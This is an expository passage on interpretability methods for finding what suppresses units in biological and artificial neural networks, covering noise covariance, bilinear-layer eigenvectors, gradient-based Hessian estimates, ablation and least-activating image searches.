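*Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (2018) notes that units in later layers of convolutional networks respond to larger regions and more complex patterns. Early units respond to edges, later ones to textures, and final-layer units to whole classes of object. The larger regions alone increase the number of samples that covariance analysis needs. The table gives the size of the region that affects a unit in the last layer of each VGG16 block, and the number of triggered samples needed to reveal a suppressive variance of 0.9.

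| Block | Region in pixels | Input numbers | Triggered samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 × 5 | 75 | 7,500 |
| 2 | 14 × 14 | 588 | 58,800 |
| 3 | 40 × 40 | 4,800 | 480,000 |
| 4 | 92 × 92 | 25,392 | 2.5 million |
| 5 | 196 × 196 | 115,248 | 11.5 million |

A modern computer can handle these numbers, although the covariance matrix for the fifth block would need about 53 gigabytes. The bigger problem is that white noise rarely contains the patterns that deep units respond to.

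Suppose a unit in the third block has a driving filter that covers all 4,800 input numbers. If the noise has variance 1, so does the filter's output, and the highest output from a million noise images will be about 4.9. An image with the same overall contrast that consists entirely of the filter's pattern produces an output of √4,800, or about 69, so the best noise image contains only 7% as much of the pattern. If the unit's threshold is 10% of the pure pattern's output, it will respond to roughly one noise image in 500 billion. Raising the contrast of the noise would get more images over the threshold, but it would also strengthen every other pattern in them.

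Finding a suppressor is harder because the noise has to contain the driver as well. Suppose a one-sided suppressor silences the unit completely, but only in the 0.1% of noise images that contain the most of the suppressor's pattern. Losing those images reduces the triggered variance by about 1%, so finding the suppressor takes around 10,000 triggered samples per dimension, or 48 million in all. If one noise image in a thousand drives the unit, the experiment needs 48 billion images, which would take more than two months at two minutes per million.

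*Prune and distill* (2022) measured how much information the activations of single VGG-16 units carry about simple properties of an image. Information about contrast rose until the third convolutional layer and then fell sharply, eventually to less than in an untrained network. White noise images differ from one another mainly in fine detail, and much of that difference may never reach a deep unit.

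Borji and Lin got poor results with seven networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They used a million images of structured noise, which should work better than white noise, but each network left between 539 and 999 of the classes without any images. Two networks assigned every image to a single class. The best set of templates classified 0.18% of real photographs correctly, compared with 0.1% by chance.

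Depth may have caused the empty classes, but so may image size, since the noise images were 32 by 32 pixels and the networks were trained on images of 224 by 224. A network with only one hidden layer also had an empty class, as it never classified white noise as the digit 1.

A class that the network assigns to no images has no triggered inputs, and one it assigns to every image has a triggered variance of 1 in all directions, the same as the noise. An experimenter with access to the network can avoid both problems by using each class's score instead of the winning label, because the score varies from image to image even when the label doesn't. But covariance analysis would then measure how the score curves around noise images, which may differ from how it curves around photographs.

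Borji and Lin's results suggest that directions found with noise can have less effect on real inputs than on noise. When they mixed a digit's template in equal parts with noise, their MNIST network classified the mixture as that digit 20.7% of the time. When they used a real digit instead of noise, the rate was 10.2%, barely above chance, and it rose to 21.4% when the mixture was 80% template. Because the templates are averages, they are much fainter than the digits, but they are just as faint in the mixtures with noise.

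### Structured noise and noise around a real input

Structured noise contains more of what a unit is likely to respond to than white noise does. Borji and Lin described each MNIST training digit as a sum of 960 Gabor wavelets, which are small striped patches. They found the 250 combinations of wavelets that accounted for 96.1% of the variation among digits, and made noise by giving each combination a random strength. The resulting templates classified 35.5% of test digits correctly, up from 25.8% with white noise. But a similar method reduced accuracy from 23.71% to 21.67% on the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10.

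An autoencoder, a network that compresses images and reconstructs them, produced faintly digit-like images after brief training on digits. About 100 of these images were enough to give recognisable templates, compared with about 10,000 samples of white noise. Some of this improvement is circular, because an average of digit-like images tends to look like a digit whatever the classifier has learned.

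Structured noise also makes covariance analysis less demanding by reducing the number of dimensions, here from 784 to 250. But the samples may be spread very unevenly across classes. When Borji and Lin ran a million structured images through a network that classifies clothing, it labelled 484,047 as bags, 203 as sneakers and 3 as sandals. With Gaussian strengths, the bag images would be enough to reveal a suppressor that reduced the variance by about 2.3%. The sneaker and sandal classes have fewer samples than dimensions, so no suppressor could stand out from the noise.

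With structured noise, however, the analysis can find only suppressors that the noise contains. MNIST digits leave the corners of the image blank, so noise built from them hardly varies there. An analysis using this noise would probably have missed the x-shaped patch that white noise revealed.

The pixels of images from a generator are not Gaussian, so covariance analysis on them can return false axes. An experimenter can avoid this by drawing the generator's input numbers from a Gaussian distribution and computing the covariance of those numbers instead of the pixels. The generator and the unit together form one function of a Gaussian input, so Stein's identity applies exactly. The resulting axes describe changes to the generator's input, and a person can see what these changes do by generating the images.

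Another solution is to add noise to an input that already drives the unit. Borji and Lin did this with networks that distinguished two digits, mixing real digits with noise in about 10 million trials, although they again computed only averages. This design helps in studying suppression because every trial includes an input that drives the unit. If the unit in the earlier example responds on nearly every trial, the experiment needs about 48 million images instead of 48 billion, and takes about an hour and a half instead of two months.

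## Reading suppression from weights and gradients

Noise experiments use only a unit's inputs and responses, because physiologists can rarely record anything else. Researchers running an artificial network can also read its weights and compute any unit's gradient. The weights alone give the suppressive directions exactly for one type of layer, without sampling. Gradients can replace much of the sampling in ordinary networks.

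### A layer with an exact answer

When researchers refer to a language model's neurons, they usually mean the hidden units of its multi-layer perceptron (MLP) layers. In most recent models, each neuron applies two filters to its input, passes one result through a nonlinear function, and multiplies it by the other. A *bilinear layer* omits the nonlinear function, so a neuron with filters w and v computes (w·x)(v·x).

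Each output of the layer is a weighted sum of these products, so it has the form

xᵀQx = λ₁(e₁·x)² + λ₂(e₂·x)² + …,

where Q is a symmetric matrix computed from the weights, and the e's and λ's are its eigenvectors and eigenvalues. Squares are never negative, so a term with a negative eigenvalue can only subtract from the output. A generalized quadratic model has to estimate such a matrix from responses, but here the analyst can calculate it.

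In *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability*, Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024) did this for a network with one bilinear layer, trained on MNIST digits. Each digit had 512 eigenvalues, but only a small fraction were far from zero. For the digit 5, the two strongest driving eigenvectors detected the horizontal stroke at the top in different positions, and the next two detected the bottom of the digit. The suppressive eigenvectors were harder to interpret, but generally detected strokes that rule out a 5. One of them responded to an upward curve in the top right, where a 5 has its horizontal stroke.

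*Weight-based Decomposition* (Pearce, Dooms and Rigg, 2024), an earlier paper from the same project, gives a clearer example of what a suppressive direction can explain. The strongest driving eigenvector for the digit 1 responded most to images of 4s, which have a similar vertical stroke. Someone who saw only this eigenvector would expect the network to confuse the two digits. The strongest suppressive eigenvector responded to horizontal lines in the middle of the image, which a 4 has and a 1 lacks, so the researchers expect it to cancel the response to 4s. One could test this by deleting that eigenvector and counting how many 4s the network then classifies as 1s.

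Different training runs produced similar top eigenvectors, with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to 0.9 depending on the size of the network. Two unrelated directions would score close to 0. This comparison covered only the most important eigenvector for each digit, and the earlier paper measured similarity only for driving eigenvectors, so neither result establishes that suppressive directions are equally stable.

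Some directions may also be accidents of training. Pearce and colleagues trained a network to classify an image as resembling either a particular 1 or its photographic negative. One driving eigenvector was enough for the task, but the trained network also had a weak suppressive eigenvector that seemed to penalise diagonal shapes. The researchers attributed it to overfitting, and it disappeared when they regularised the training more strongly. For a detector, such accidental suppressors could be the most troublesome kind, because nobody would think to look for them.

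Pearce and colleagues also used the driving eigenvectors of a digit to build faint masks that fool the network, without having to run it. Adding a mask to images of other digits lowered the network's accuracy much more than adding the same mask with its pixels shuffled, and made the network answer with the chosen digit more often. Masks built from suppressive eigenvectors would test whether the network can be made to miss a digit that is there.

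### Negative eigenvalues from an AND gate

A negative eigenvalue does not always mean that some input suppresses the unit. For example, if a single bilinear neuron has filters w and v with length 1 and cosine similarity c, its matrix has eigenvalues (1 + c)/2 along w + v and (c − 1)/2 along w − v. One is positive and the other negative unless the filters are identical or exactly opposite.

Now suppose that the filter outputs are the amounts a and b of two features that can't be negative, such as the latents of a sparse autoencoder. The output is

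ab = ¼(a + b)² − ¼(a − b)².

This is an AND gate, which responds only when both features are present. Increasing either feature never lowers the output. The negative term only cancels what a or b alone would contribute through the positive term.

Pearce and colleagues describe a circuit of this kind in a six-layer language model trained on simple stories. One latent became active on words such as "not" and "never" and made the model more likely to continue with words such as "good". Its matrix had two outlying eigenvalues, 0.62 and −0.66. The latent required both a negation and a context in which the model would otherwise have predicted a negative word such as "bad". Neither had much effect alone, so the eigenvalue of −0.66 came mostly from this AND gate.

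The researchers found a real suppressor in the circuit by rewriting Q as a table of interactions between features. One feature that predicted positive words interacted negatively with a negation feature, so the two together lowered the latent's activation. When the features can't be negative, an analyst should therefore look for negative entries in this table rather than rely on negative eigenvalues.

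A broader test covered many latents in three bilinear language models. A single eigenvector predicted a latent's activation with an average correlation of about 0.65, and with two eigenvectors most latents had a correlation above 0.75. But these correlations cover only inputs on which the latent was active, so they provide little evidence about whether the negative eigenvectors explain why a latent stays off, which is what we need to know to understand a missed detection.

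### More layers, and other kinds of layer

With two bilinear layers, the sign of an eigenvalue in the first layer no longer determines its effect on the output. In the two-layer digit network of Pearce and colleagues, each digit typically had one strong driving and one strong suppressive eigenvector in the second layer. The suppressive one contributes a term of the form

−(p − n)²,

where p and n are the amounts that first-layer directions with positive and negative eigenvalues add up to. Either amount lowers the score on its own, but equal amounts cancel.

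For the digit 6, p measured sharp lines that do not belong in a 6, and n measured vague shapes that resemble one. The researchers hypothesize that the vague shapes help the network reject other digits that look roughly like a 6. A real 6 also contains the sharp lines that drive the score, so it overcomes the penalty, while the other digits do not. If so, a suppressor can look like a blurred version of what the unit detects, and a person might easily mistake it for a driver.

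The number of first-layer directions grows exponentially with the number of layers. The method also does not handle attention, the part of a language model that moves information between words. Pearce and colleagues don't expect the full decomposition to be useful by itself for large models. The single-layer version is more practical, but it describes suppression in terms of the previous layer's activations, so someone still has to work out which inputs produce them.

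Bilinear layers perform almost as well as standard ones, but few models use them. The researchers converted TinyLlama-1.1B, a small existing language model, to use bilinear layers by training it further on relatively little data. A developer who wanted an inspectable detector could also build one with a bilinear layer from the start.

### Gradients in place of responses

For other networks, Stein's identity has a version that uses gradients. With Gaussian inputs of variance 1 in every direction,

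E[x ∇fᵀ] = E[∇²f].

The analyst draws many random inputs and computes the unit's gradient at each one. Multiplying every entry of an input by every entry of the gradient there gives a table, and the analyst averages these tables over all the inputs. Averaging the mean table with its transpose makes it symmetric, and its eigenvectors with negative eigenvalues are the suppressive directions.

For a ReLU network, Hessians computed at random inputs average to zero, however many inputs are used. The network divides its input space into regions and computes a linear function within each, so its second derivatives are zero everywhere except on the borders between regions. A random input has no chance of landing exactly on a border.

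The gradient version works because the gradient changes from one region to the next. For a plain ReLU, r = max(0, x₁), the gradient is 0 when x₁ is negative and 1 when it is positive. The average of x₁ times the gradient is 0.399, which is exactly the curvature at the kink in the earlier calculation. For the unit

f = 2 + ReLU(w·x) − ReLU(v·x),

the method gives 0.399 along w and −0.399 along v. It finds the one-sided suppressor that the physiologists' standard projection would remove.

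*SmoothHess* (Torop, Masoomi and colleagues, 2023) proved that this works for any function whose slope has an upper limit, which includes every ReLU network. The average measures the Hessian of a smoothed network, whose output at each point is the original network's average output over Gaussian noise centred there. The analyst chooses the noise's standard deviation and can centre it on any input, including a real one that a detector already flags. In D dimensions, noise with standard deviation σ puts nearly all samples about σ√D from the centre. For a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels and a standard deviation of 0.1, the average therefore describes the network's behaviour about 5.5 units away from the image.

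The usual alternative is to replace every ReLU with a smooth approximation and differentiate the resulting network twice. Torop and colleagues compared the two methods on a small two-input network, trained so that the interaction between the inputs was 5, 3, 12 and −10 in the four quadrants. At the point where the quadrants meet, a balanced estimate should be the average, 2.5. Their method gave roughly 2.5 at all but the smallest noise levels. The smooth approximation did so only within a narrow range of settings, because it smooths each internal unit separately, which can weight the regions around the point unevenly.

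The example also shows how averaging can hide suppression. The inputs have a strong negative interaction in one quadrant, but their average interaction is positive. Noise with a small standard deviation, centred inside that quadrant, would reveal the negative interaction. A developer who wants to know why a detector misses a particular kind of input can therefore centre the noise on examples of that kind.

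Centring the noise on a high-scoring input makes suppression harder to identify, because the response falls in every direction near a peak of the detector's score. Only unusually fast falls suggest suppression, as in Berkes and Wiskott's analysis of quadratic units.

All of these methods require access to the network. A customer who can see only a detector's scores has to estimate the Hessian from responses, as covariance analysis does. *Hessian Estimation via Stein's Identity in Black-Box Problems* (2022) describes a method for noisy responses that needs three evaluations per step, compared with four for an older method.

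### How many samples gradients save

A gradient has one number for every input dimension, while a response is a single number, so gradients can reveal the directions a unit depends on from fewer inputs. The reduction is largest when there are only a few such directions. If a unit depends on K directions, its gradient at any input lies in the space they span, with no sampling noise outside it. Any K linearly independent gradients therefore determine that space exactly.

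The analyst can then look for suppression within that subspace. Suppose a unit depends on 10 directions of a 3,072-dimensional image, and the triggered variance along one of them falls to 0.9. Covariance analysis on the full image needs about 307,200 triggered samples to reveal that direction. In the 10-dimensional subspace, the same formula gives about 1,000 samples, although it is only a rough guide with so few dimensions.

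Real units seldom depend on exactly 10 directions, so the analyst has to look for a space that contains most of the gradients' variation. The standard tool is the *average gradient outer product*,

G = E[∇f ∇fᵀ].

The eigenvalue of G along a direction is the average squared slope of the response in that direction. The inputs don't have to be Gaussian, so an analyst can use photographs or activations from real text. But a squared slope is never negative, so G doesn't show whether a direction raises or lowers the response. The table compares G with the expected Hessian for three units, using Gaussian inputs and perpendicular filters w and v of length 1.

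| Unit | Eigenvalues of the expected Hessian | Eigenvalues of G |
|---|---|---|
| 2 + ReLU(w·x) − ReLU(v·x) | 0.40 along w, −0.40 along v | 0.75 along w − v, 0.25 along w + v |
| 2 + ReLU(w·x) + ReLU(v·x) | 0.40 along w, 0.40 along v | 0.75 along w + v, 0.25 along w − v |
| c − x₂² + x₂⁴/6 | 0 | 2.67 along x₂ |

G has the same eigenvalues for the first two units, although v suppresses one and drives the other. In the third unit, G finds the suppressor that covariance analysis misses. G and the Hessian are therefore useful together, because G identifies the directions that affect a unit, and the Hessian, or a direct measurement along each direction, shows which of them suppress it.

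Gradients can also miss suppression. A ReLU unit that is off has a gradient of zero, so the analyst should take the gradient of the value before the ReLU. Even then, a divisive suppressor appears in the gradient only on inputs that also drive the unit.

A study of the auditory cortex suggests that the relevant space can be small even for a nonlinear unit. David and colleagues (2025), in *Convolutional neural networks describe encoding subspaces of local circuits in auditory cortex*, trained a convolutional network to predict how neurons in awake ferrets respond to natural sounds. At each moment of the sound, they computed the network's gradient with respect to its input, which is the linear filter that best matches the network's local behaviour. They then found the directions along which these filters varied most. Between 2 and 10 directions usually accounted for 90% of the variance. A new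 model that received only the sound's components along those directions predicted the neurons' responses almost as well as the full network.

This step discards the sign, as G does. The researchers recovered it by plotting the responses within the small space, where some neurons showed patterns consistent with contrast gain control, a form of divisive suppression. The result is encouraging for work on artificial units, but the network modeled neurons in the primary auditory cortex, and a unit deep in a language model may depend on many more directions.

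### Which internal units do the suppressing

Once an analyst knows which inputs suppress a unit, they can look for the parts of the network that carry the effect. An internal unit's *contribution* to an output is roughly its activation multiplied by the output's gradient with respect to it. If a unit has an activation of 3 and the gradient is −2, it contributes −6. A list of active units would include this one but wouldn't show that it lowers the output.

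Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, measured how channels in the image classifier ResNet-50 contributed to its output on 50,000 photographs. They used integrated gradients, which averages the gradient along a path from a neutral input to the real one, so that the contributions add up to the output. They summed each channel's positive and negative contributions separately. In early layers the two totals rose and fell together, so a channel that strongly supported the network's answer in some parts of an image also strongly opposed it in others. In later layers this correlation faded, and each channel's contributions tended to have a single sign. Suppressive channels should therefore be easier to identify late in the network.

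The researchers then used a sparse autoencoder to group channels that contribute together. Switching off the top 2% of channels for "black widow", chosen from two of these groups, made the network much worse at recognising black widow spiders but had little effect on other classes. They could also trace each group's contribution back to the image, and groups associated with violins highlighted shiny wood and hands. But these groups used only positive contributions. The same steps with negative contributions would produce pictures of what suppresses a class, which the researchers leave to future work.

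The choice of output also matters. Melander and colleagues measured contributions to the winning class of each image, so their data leave out the effect of suppression on any class it kept from winning. To study missed detections, a developer would have to measure contributions to the detector's own score on inputs it missed.

### Ablation reverses the sign

Another way to measure influence is *ablation*, which means switching off one feature and seeing how another changes. In this context, "inhibitory" can mean the opposite of what a physiologist would expect.

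*Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models* (Kendiukhov, 2026) examines Geneformer and scGPT, two networks trained on measurements of gene activity in individual cells. Kendiukhov switched off latents one at a time and recorded the changes in latents of later layers. In the largest of four conditions, 120 latents had 52,116 significant effects on later ones. Kendiukhov classed 65% to 89% of effects as inhibitory and described this as "inhibitory dominance".

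But Kendiukhov calls an effect inhibitory when switching off the first latent lowers the second, which means the first latent normally supports the second. For example, a latent for DNA repair raises a latent for the response to DNA damage. The effects labeled excitatory are the suppressive ones, because switching off the first latent raises the second. Kendiukhov explains both cases correctly, but a reader who saw only the headline figure would conclude that these networks work mainly by suppression.

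| Change to the first feature | Second feature | Effect of the first on the second |
|---|---|---|
| Switched off | Falls | Drives it (called inhibitory in the study) |
| Switched off | Rises | Suppresses it (called excitatory in the study) |
| Increased | Rises | Drives it |
| Increased | Falls | Suppresses it |

On this reading, between about 11% and 35% of the effects were suppressive. That may be an underestimate, because ablation misses suppressors whose targets have no driver in the inputs tested. Switching off a driver lowers an active latent, but switching off a suppressor raises a silent latent only if something else is driving it.

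### Positive and negative activations of one neuron

A ReLU neuron has nothing to pass on when its input is suppressive, because its output stops at zero. The gated neurons in most recent language models can have strongly negative activations. Such a neuron computes

a = SiLU(g·x) × (u·x)

and adds a times a fixed vector w to the model's running activations. SiLU is a smooth relative of the ReLU that stays close to zero for large negative numbers and close to the number itself for large positive ones. The filter g acts as a gate.

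| g·x | u·x | Activation a | What the neuron adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 11.8 | 11.8 times w |
| 4 | −3 | −11.8 | −11.8 times w |
| −4 | 3 | −0.2 | Almost nothing |
| −4 | −3 | 0.2 | Almost nothing |

Two kinds of input can therefore lower a positive activation. Closing the gate scales the response toward zero, much as a divisive suppressor does. Reversing the sign of u·x makes the activation negative, so the neuron adds the opposite vector. An analyst can read both filters from the weights. When the gate is wide open, the neuron is nearly bilinear, so the earlier formula applies and g − u is a suppressive direction.

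Whether a strongly negative activation counts as suppression depends on how the rest of the model uses it. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, Anthropic, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that helps the model produce "John" for both the password cracker John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron's gate is open only when its activation is negative, so it promotes "John" by adding −w. An analysis that treated its lowest activations as inactivity would miss everything the neuron does.

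The example is part of a wider argument about whether single neurons are worth studying. Researchers had largely turned to sparse autoencoders because many neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata argues that most neurons are understandable. The essay treats a neuron's positive and negative activations as two separate *poles*. In preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and the researchers did not yet understand the remaining 2% to 4%.

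The companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), provides more direct evidence that negative activations matter. In another Qwen model, most of a neuron's influence on later computation came from the top 3% and the bottom 3% of its activations. Setting the weakest 92.2% of activations to zero raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. AI agents also experimented on neurons and wrote descriptions of them. A judge model could use a description to predict whether the neuron would fire in a passage, with 95% accuracy against random text.

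Shone and Dunlap studied neurons from the output side and found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, they describe a neuron as a steering vector that the context switches on. Its two poles add exactly opposite vectors, so the negative pole works against anything the positive pole directly promotes.

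These results support describing the two poles separately, but they don't show how the poles are related. The 90% figure counts each pole separately, so it would be the same whether a neuron's negative pole responded to the opposite of what its positive pole detects or to something unrelated. If the neuron is used as a detector and its poles are opposites, a negative activation is evidence that the property the positive pole detects is absent. But if the poles are unrelated, an input could contain both that property and whatever drives the negative pole, and their effects could cancel.

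Cammarata notes that the figure also depends on judgement, since it changes with the cut-off for weak activations and with what counts as one job. A critical reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), has not yet tested the figure, but it did test the claim that only a few neurons matter at a time. Across 23 open models, it measured how many neurons a model must keep on each token (a word or part of a word) to limit the rise in error to 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000.

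That number limits how far anyone can trace suppression by hand. Arora and colleagues' automated method for tracing circuits through neurons makes the search more manageable. But a trace still ends in filters such as g and u, which are directions in the model's activations. To learn what closes a gate or reverses a sign, a person still needs to see inputs that do it.

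## Searching for the inputs that activate a unit least

The most direct way to find what suppresses a unit is to search for the input that gives it the lowest response. Researchers have done this with images for real neurons and network units, and it works even on deep units that hardly respond to noise. But the search returns single images rather than a subspace, and how much one can learn about suppression from an image depends on the constraints on the search.

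### Two ways to search

Gradient descent builds an image from random noise. The researcher computes the gradient of the unit's response with respect to every pixel, changes each pixel slightly in the direction that lowers the response, and repeats this a few hundred times. Higher contrast alone can often lower the response, so the researcher usually fixes the image's length (the square root of the sum of its squared pixel values).

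The alternative is to run a large collection of photographs through the network and keep those with the lowest responses. This needs no gradients and returns only realistic images, but it can't find a suppressor that no photograph contains. The results also improve slowly as images are added. *A Tale of Two Tails* (Gondur, Stan and colleagues, 2026) searched collections of different sizes for the images that most and least activated a model of one neuron. The number of images had to grow exponentially for the response to change in equal steps, and the results didn't resemble those from 30 million images until the collection reached a million. The paper also introduces a program that moves from each image to the most promising of its nearest neighbours. It often came close to the best of the 30 million after testing only 10,000.

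Gradient descent, like other gradient methods, should use the unit's value before the ReLU. A ranking of images should use that value too, because after the ReLU all the images that turn the unit off have the same value, zero.

For the example unit from the first section, z = (3x₁ − x₂²)/(1 + x₃²), the lowest z among inputs of length 2 is −6.25, at x₁ = −1.5 and x₂ = ±1.32. An image of this input would blend the negative of the driver with the subtractive suppressor, and a person looking at it couldn't tell them apart. At length 10, x₁ is still −1.5 but x₂ is ±9.89, so the image would show almost only the suppressor. The divisive input x₃ is zero at both lengths.

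The search finds x₃ only if a driver stays in the image. If we hold x₁ at 2 and make a change of length 2 in the other directions, the response falls most when x₃ = ±2.

### Digital twins of visual neurons

Neuroscientists train a *digital twin*, a deep network that predicts a real neuron's responses, and search the twin instead of the neuron. They do this because nobody can compute a real neuron's gradient or show it a million photographs.

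*Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* applies both kinds of search to twins of neurons in macaque V1 and V4, a later visual area that responds to shape, colour and texture. The researchers kept only the neurons whose twins predicted their average responses to new images with a correlation above 0.4, which left 443 in V1 and 205 in V4. They then ran 1.2 million photographs through the twins.

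A neuron that is silent at rest can't show suppression, so the researchers studied the least activating images only for neurons with graded responses, which made up most of the sample. They then checked the recorded response to the test image that the twin had ranked lowest. For graded neurons, this response was typically below the neuron's firing rate during a grey screen. For the other neurons, it could fall anywhere in the neuron's range, because they responded so little to most images that there was hardly any ranking to predict.

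The least activating images of a graded neuron also resembled one another. A model of human similarity judgements rated a neuron's ten least activating images as more alike than random images for all 168 graded neurons tested in V4 and 281 of 315 in V1. This similarity is evidence of suppression, because images that merely fail to drive a neuron can be unrelated to one another. The researchers found the same pattern in three visual areas of the mouse.

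For comparison, they simulated a simple cell and a complex cell with the same filter and showed each 200,000 images. The simple cell's least activating images contained its preferred stripes with the light and dark bands shifted. The complex cell's least activating images had nothing obvious in common. In real V1 neurons, the least activating images also differed from the most activating ones in orientation, stripe width and texture, which neither simulated cell explains.

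But neither simulated cell had a suppressive filter, and covariance analysis had already shown that many V1 neurons have several. A more informative control would be a simulated cell with the suppressive filters that Rust and colleagues found. If its least activating images looked like those of real neurons, the search would have confirmed the covariance results without revealing a new kind of suppression.

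The researchers also measured how well the two extremes predict a neuron's responses. They scored about 200,000 images by their similarity to the neuron's most and least activating images. For graded V4 neurons, these two scores explained 23% of the variance in the twin's responses on average, compared with 4% when random images replaced both extremes. Replacing only the least activating images also made the predictions worse, so the suppressive images help predict the responses.

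### What the reviewers doubted

One reviewer questioned whether the researchers had ruled out contrast as the cause of the low responses. The researchers had given all images the same vector length, but this fully equalises contrast only for a linear neuron. A nonlinear neuron may also respond to how the contrast is arranged, for example in a few sharp edges or a faint texture. The researchers now acknowledge in the paper that contrast may still have some effect, particularly on suppression.

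Results from another laboratory suggest that contrast is probably not the main explanation in V4. Gondur and colleagues compared 34 visual properties of the images that most and least activated their models of V4 neurons. Averaged across neurons, contrast and the other properties differed little between the two groups.

The reviewer also worried that the V4 results might be unreliable because only about half of the V4 neurons had passed the accuracy test. The researchers replied that V4 neurons are harder to predict and that the twins lacked information about the image's surroundings and the preceding images. They also said they had analysed only neurons with accurate twins. This restriction protects the results from inaccurate twins, but it doesn't show whether the other half of the V4 neurons have suppressive features too.

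The reviewer's last major question was what the new suppressive dimensions are, since earlier studies had already found that natural images can suppress neurons selectively. The researchers cited more of that work and argued that their contribution was the broader principle that neurons in an area draw their driving and suppressive features from a common set. The reviewer accepted the revision, although it contained no new analyses. The researchers acknowledge in the paper that they have not yet measured which properties make an image suppressive.

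### Suppressing real V4 neurons

Gondur and colleagues tested their models' predictions on the real neurons. They ranked 500,000 photographs by predicted response for each model neuron, then showed the highest and lowest ten or twelve to the monkeys in a later session, along with about 750 random photographs. For a typical neuron, the predicted best images drew a stronger response than 98.5% of the random ones, while the predicted worst images drew a stronger response than only 5.5%.

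The models predicted weak responses somewhat less accurately than strong ones. About 11 of the 750 random photographs activated a typical neuron more than the images chosen to activate it, while about 41 suppressed it more than the images chosen to suppress it. These suppressing images still lowered the neuron's firing rate below its level during the blank screen that followed, so they did suppress the neuron rather than just fail to activate it.

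The researchers also compared photographs with images made by gradient descent, using 130 neurons. Both kinds of image excited the neurons about equally, but the photographs suppressed them significantly more. This suggests that gradient descent had partly exploited errors in the models of the neurons. An artificial unit doesn't need such a model, so its gradients are exact, but gradient descent may still produce images unlike any the network receives in use.

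Knowing what drives a neuron did not help predict what suppresses it. Two model neurons with similar preferred images usually had different least-activating images. If artificial units are similar, a developer can't infer which inputs suppress a detector from the examples that activate it most, and will have to search for them.

### Describing suppressors in words

A set of images still needs interpretation. Lad, Franke and colleagues (2026) automated this step in *Letting the Neural Code Speak*, using the twins from the dual-feature study. The language model Gemini 3.0 Pro wrote detailed captions for each neuron's 15 most and 15 least activating photographs and summarised what each set had in common. For example, one V4 neuron preferred glossy, eye-like shapes. An image generator then made new pictures from the summaries, and the researchers shifted, rotated and resized them to get the strongest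 effect on the twin. For comparison, they did the same with random photographs.

| Neurons and test | Best picture made from the description | Best random photograph |
|---|---|---|
| V4, response above the 95th percentile | 96.1% | 8.8% |
| V4, response below the 5th percentile | 97.6% | 13.3% |
| V1, response above the 95th percentile | 96.1% | 8.1% |
| V1, response below the 5th percentile | 56.6% | 23.5% |

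The percentages are the share of neurons that reached each threshold, and the percentiles refer to the twin's responses to natural images. The V4 result shows that a short description can capture enough about a suppressor to recreate it, at least for the twin. Nobody has shown these pictures to a monkey, and Gondur and colleagues' synthesised images suppressed real neurons less effectively than photographs did. The captioning model, the image generator and the V4 twin were also trained on similar photographs, so they may agree with one another more than with a neuron.

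In V1, the suppressive descriptions tended to work either well or not at all. They pushed 47.8% of neurons below the 1st percentile, but 40.5% never fell below the 10th. Lad and colleagues suggest that language and image generators may handle fine details such as exact orientation poorly, but this is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the same method successfully drove 96.1% of V1 neurons. Lad and colleagues also suggest that many different inputs may suppress a V1 neuron, and that a single description merges them. This fits the covariance results, in which one V1 neuron could have several suppressive filters.

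### Pasting suppressors into images

Hesse and colleagues used the same kind of search to find encoded absences in artificial networks. They define a unit as encoding the absence of a concept if adding that concept to the input lowers the unit's activation.

The first test used a network small enough to check by hand, modelled on a motion-detecting circuit in flies. Its first layer detects rightward and leftward motion. One output subtracts leftward from rightward motion, and the other averages the two. The most activating input for the subtracting output shows only rightward motion, and the least activating input shows leftward motion, which suppresses the output. The averaging output's lowest response was zero, so the search correctly found no suppressor for it.

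They also trained a small network to detect whether an image contained a green pixel. As expected, the output for "no green" learned a negative connection to green. But red pixels came to suppress the output for "green", although they carried no information about the right answer. Pearce and colleagues' digit network had also learned a suppressor that its task didn't require.

The main experiment used networks trained on ImageNet. For each channel in the last layer before the classifier, the researchers took the 100 images that activated it most and pasted a 48-by-48-pixel patch into a random corner of each. The table gives the average activation across channels.

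| Network | No patch | Random patch | Least activating patch | Most activating patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 2.98 | 2.68 | 0.94 | 3.88 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| ViT-B/16 | −0.14 | −0.18 | −0.24 | −0.17 |

In the two convolutional networks, the least activating patches removed most of the activation while random patches had little effect, so the suppression wasn't just from covering part of the picture or making it look unnatural. An earlier method labels units with logical formulas that can include "not", but patches chosen from its "not" labels suppressed the units no more than random patches did. A concept can be absent from every input that activates a unit and still not suppress the unit when present.

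The shift was much smaller in ViT-B/16, a transformer that divides the image into small squares. The researchers also measured it differently, using the lowest activation across the squares instead of the average. Even the most activating patches lowered this minimum slightly, so the transformer result is harder to interpret.

The drop in the convolutional networks probably overstates how much suppression reaches the rest of the network. Some of the averages in these experiments were negative, so the researchers must have averaged the values before the ReLU. Both networks apply a ReLU at every position before combining the positions. Suppose a channel has ten positions, nine with a value of 3 and one, under the patch, with a value of −17. The average is 1 before the ReLU and 2.7 after it, because the ReLU turns −17 into 0. A patch reduces the channel's output to later layers only if it lowers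 the values at positions where the channel was active. This can happen in deep layers, where each position responds to a large part of the image, but the averages don't show how often it does.

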